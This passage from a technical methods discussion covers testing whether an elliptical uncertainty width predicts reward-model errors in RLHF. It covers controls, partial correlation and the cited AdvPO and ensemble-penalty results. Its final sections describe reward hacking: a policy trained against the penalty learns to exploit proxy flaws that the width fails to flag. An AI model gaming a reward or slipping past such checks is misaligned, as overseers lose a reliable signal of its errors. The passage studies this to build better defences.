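Right-or-wrong labels also make the test less informative, because all the answers to a prompt often get the same label. This happened in 57% of the eight-answer groups in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. The errors in such a group differ only because the proxy scores differ, so the group provides little evidence about whether the width predicts mistakes. The developer should report results separately for prompts with both right and wrong answers.

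With human judges, each label is a choice between a response and its reference, and a single choice is too noisy to measure that response's error. The developer can instead group responses into quarters by width and compare the predicted and observed win rates in each quarter. The protocol produces 8,000 responses per policy, or 400 in each quarter at each stage. The standard error of each observed win rate is therefore again about 2.5 percentage points, or somewhat more because responses to the same prompt are correlated.

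### Overestimates, underestimates and controls

The penalty lowers a response's score whether the proxy overrates or underrates it. If half of the wide responses are overrated by 1 and half are underrated by 1, the width can predict the absolute error perfectly, but the penalty demotes as many underrated responses as overrated ones. Overestimates matter more for safety because training pushes the policy toward them, while underestimates show how much the penalty hurts good responses. The developer should also repeat step 5 on the highest-scoring response to each prompt, since error bars that contain the true reward for 95% of all responses may miss it for most of these.

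A large enough radius covers every error, so interpreting coverage requires a baseline, such as a constant error bar with the same average size. If the constant bar covers as many errors as ρ·w does, varying the width between responses does not improve coverage.

The control for the length of the embedding difference is especially important. A response identical to the reference has zero width and zero error, and for a linear reward both grow in proportion to the distance between the embeddings as the response moves away in a fixed direction. Some correlation would therefore appear even if M were the identity matrix. To justify using M, the width has to predict errors better than this distance does.

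The other controls use partial correlation, which removes the part of a relationship that a third variable explains. If width and error have a correlation of 0.30, width and response length 0.60, and error and response length 0.50, the partial correlation is (0.30 − 0.60 × 0.50)/√((1 − 0.60²)(1 − 0.50²)) = 0. In that case, the reward model is wrong about long responses, and a length penalty would work just as well. If the probability ratio explains the correlation instead, the ordinary KL term may be enough.

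### Testing a policy trained against the penalty

Zhang and colleagues measured the relationship between width and reward gap on responses from ordinary PPO, which does not penalise width. A policy trained with a width penalty avoids responses with large widths, so its remaining errors tend to be those that the width fails to detect. The average width stayed stable under AdvPO partly because AdvPO optimises against it, so only the gold reward shows whether the errors stayed small too.

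Suppose a policy can exploit two flaws that each make the proxy overrate a response by 1. Responses with one flaw have a width of 0.5, and responses with the other have a width of 0.1, perhaps because of feature collapse. Without a penalty, both kinds are equally likely, and the width identifies half of the exploits. With ρ = 1 and β = 0.05, the penalty makes the narrow kind exp(0.4/0.05), or about 3,000, times as likely as the wide kind. A test on the unpenalized policy would find the width useful, but almost every exploit of the penalized policy would have a small width.

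Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) found a result consistent with this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, where they penalised the variance of a five-member ensemble. The variance penalty prevented overoptimization in best-of-n sampling, but only reduced it in PPO without a KL term. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it in PPO, whereas a single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2. They did not test an elliptical width, but the difference between the two optimisers is a reason not to rely on a best-of-n test alone.

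The developer should compare the penalised and unpenalised policies at similar KL divergences, since otherwise the penalised policy may have smaller errors because it moved less. If the width predicts errors for the unpenalised policy but not for the penalised one, it is useful for monitoring ordinary training and choosing a checkpoint, but the penalised policy has learned to produce responses with small widths and large errors.
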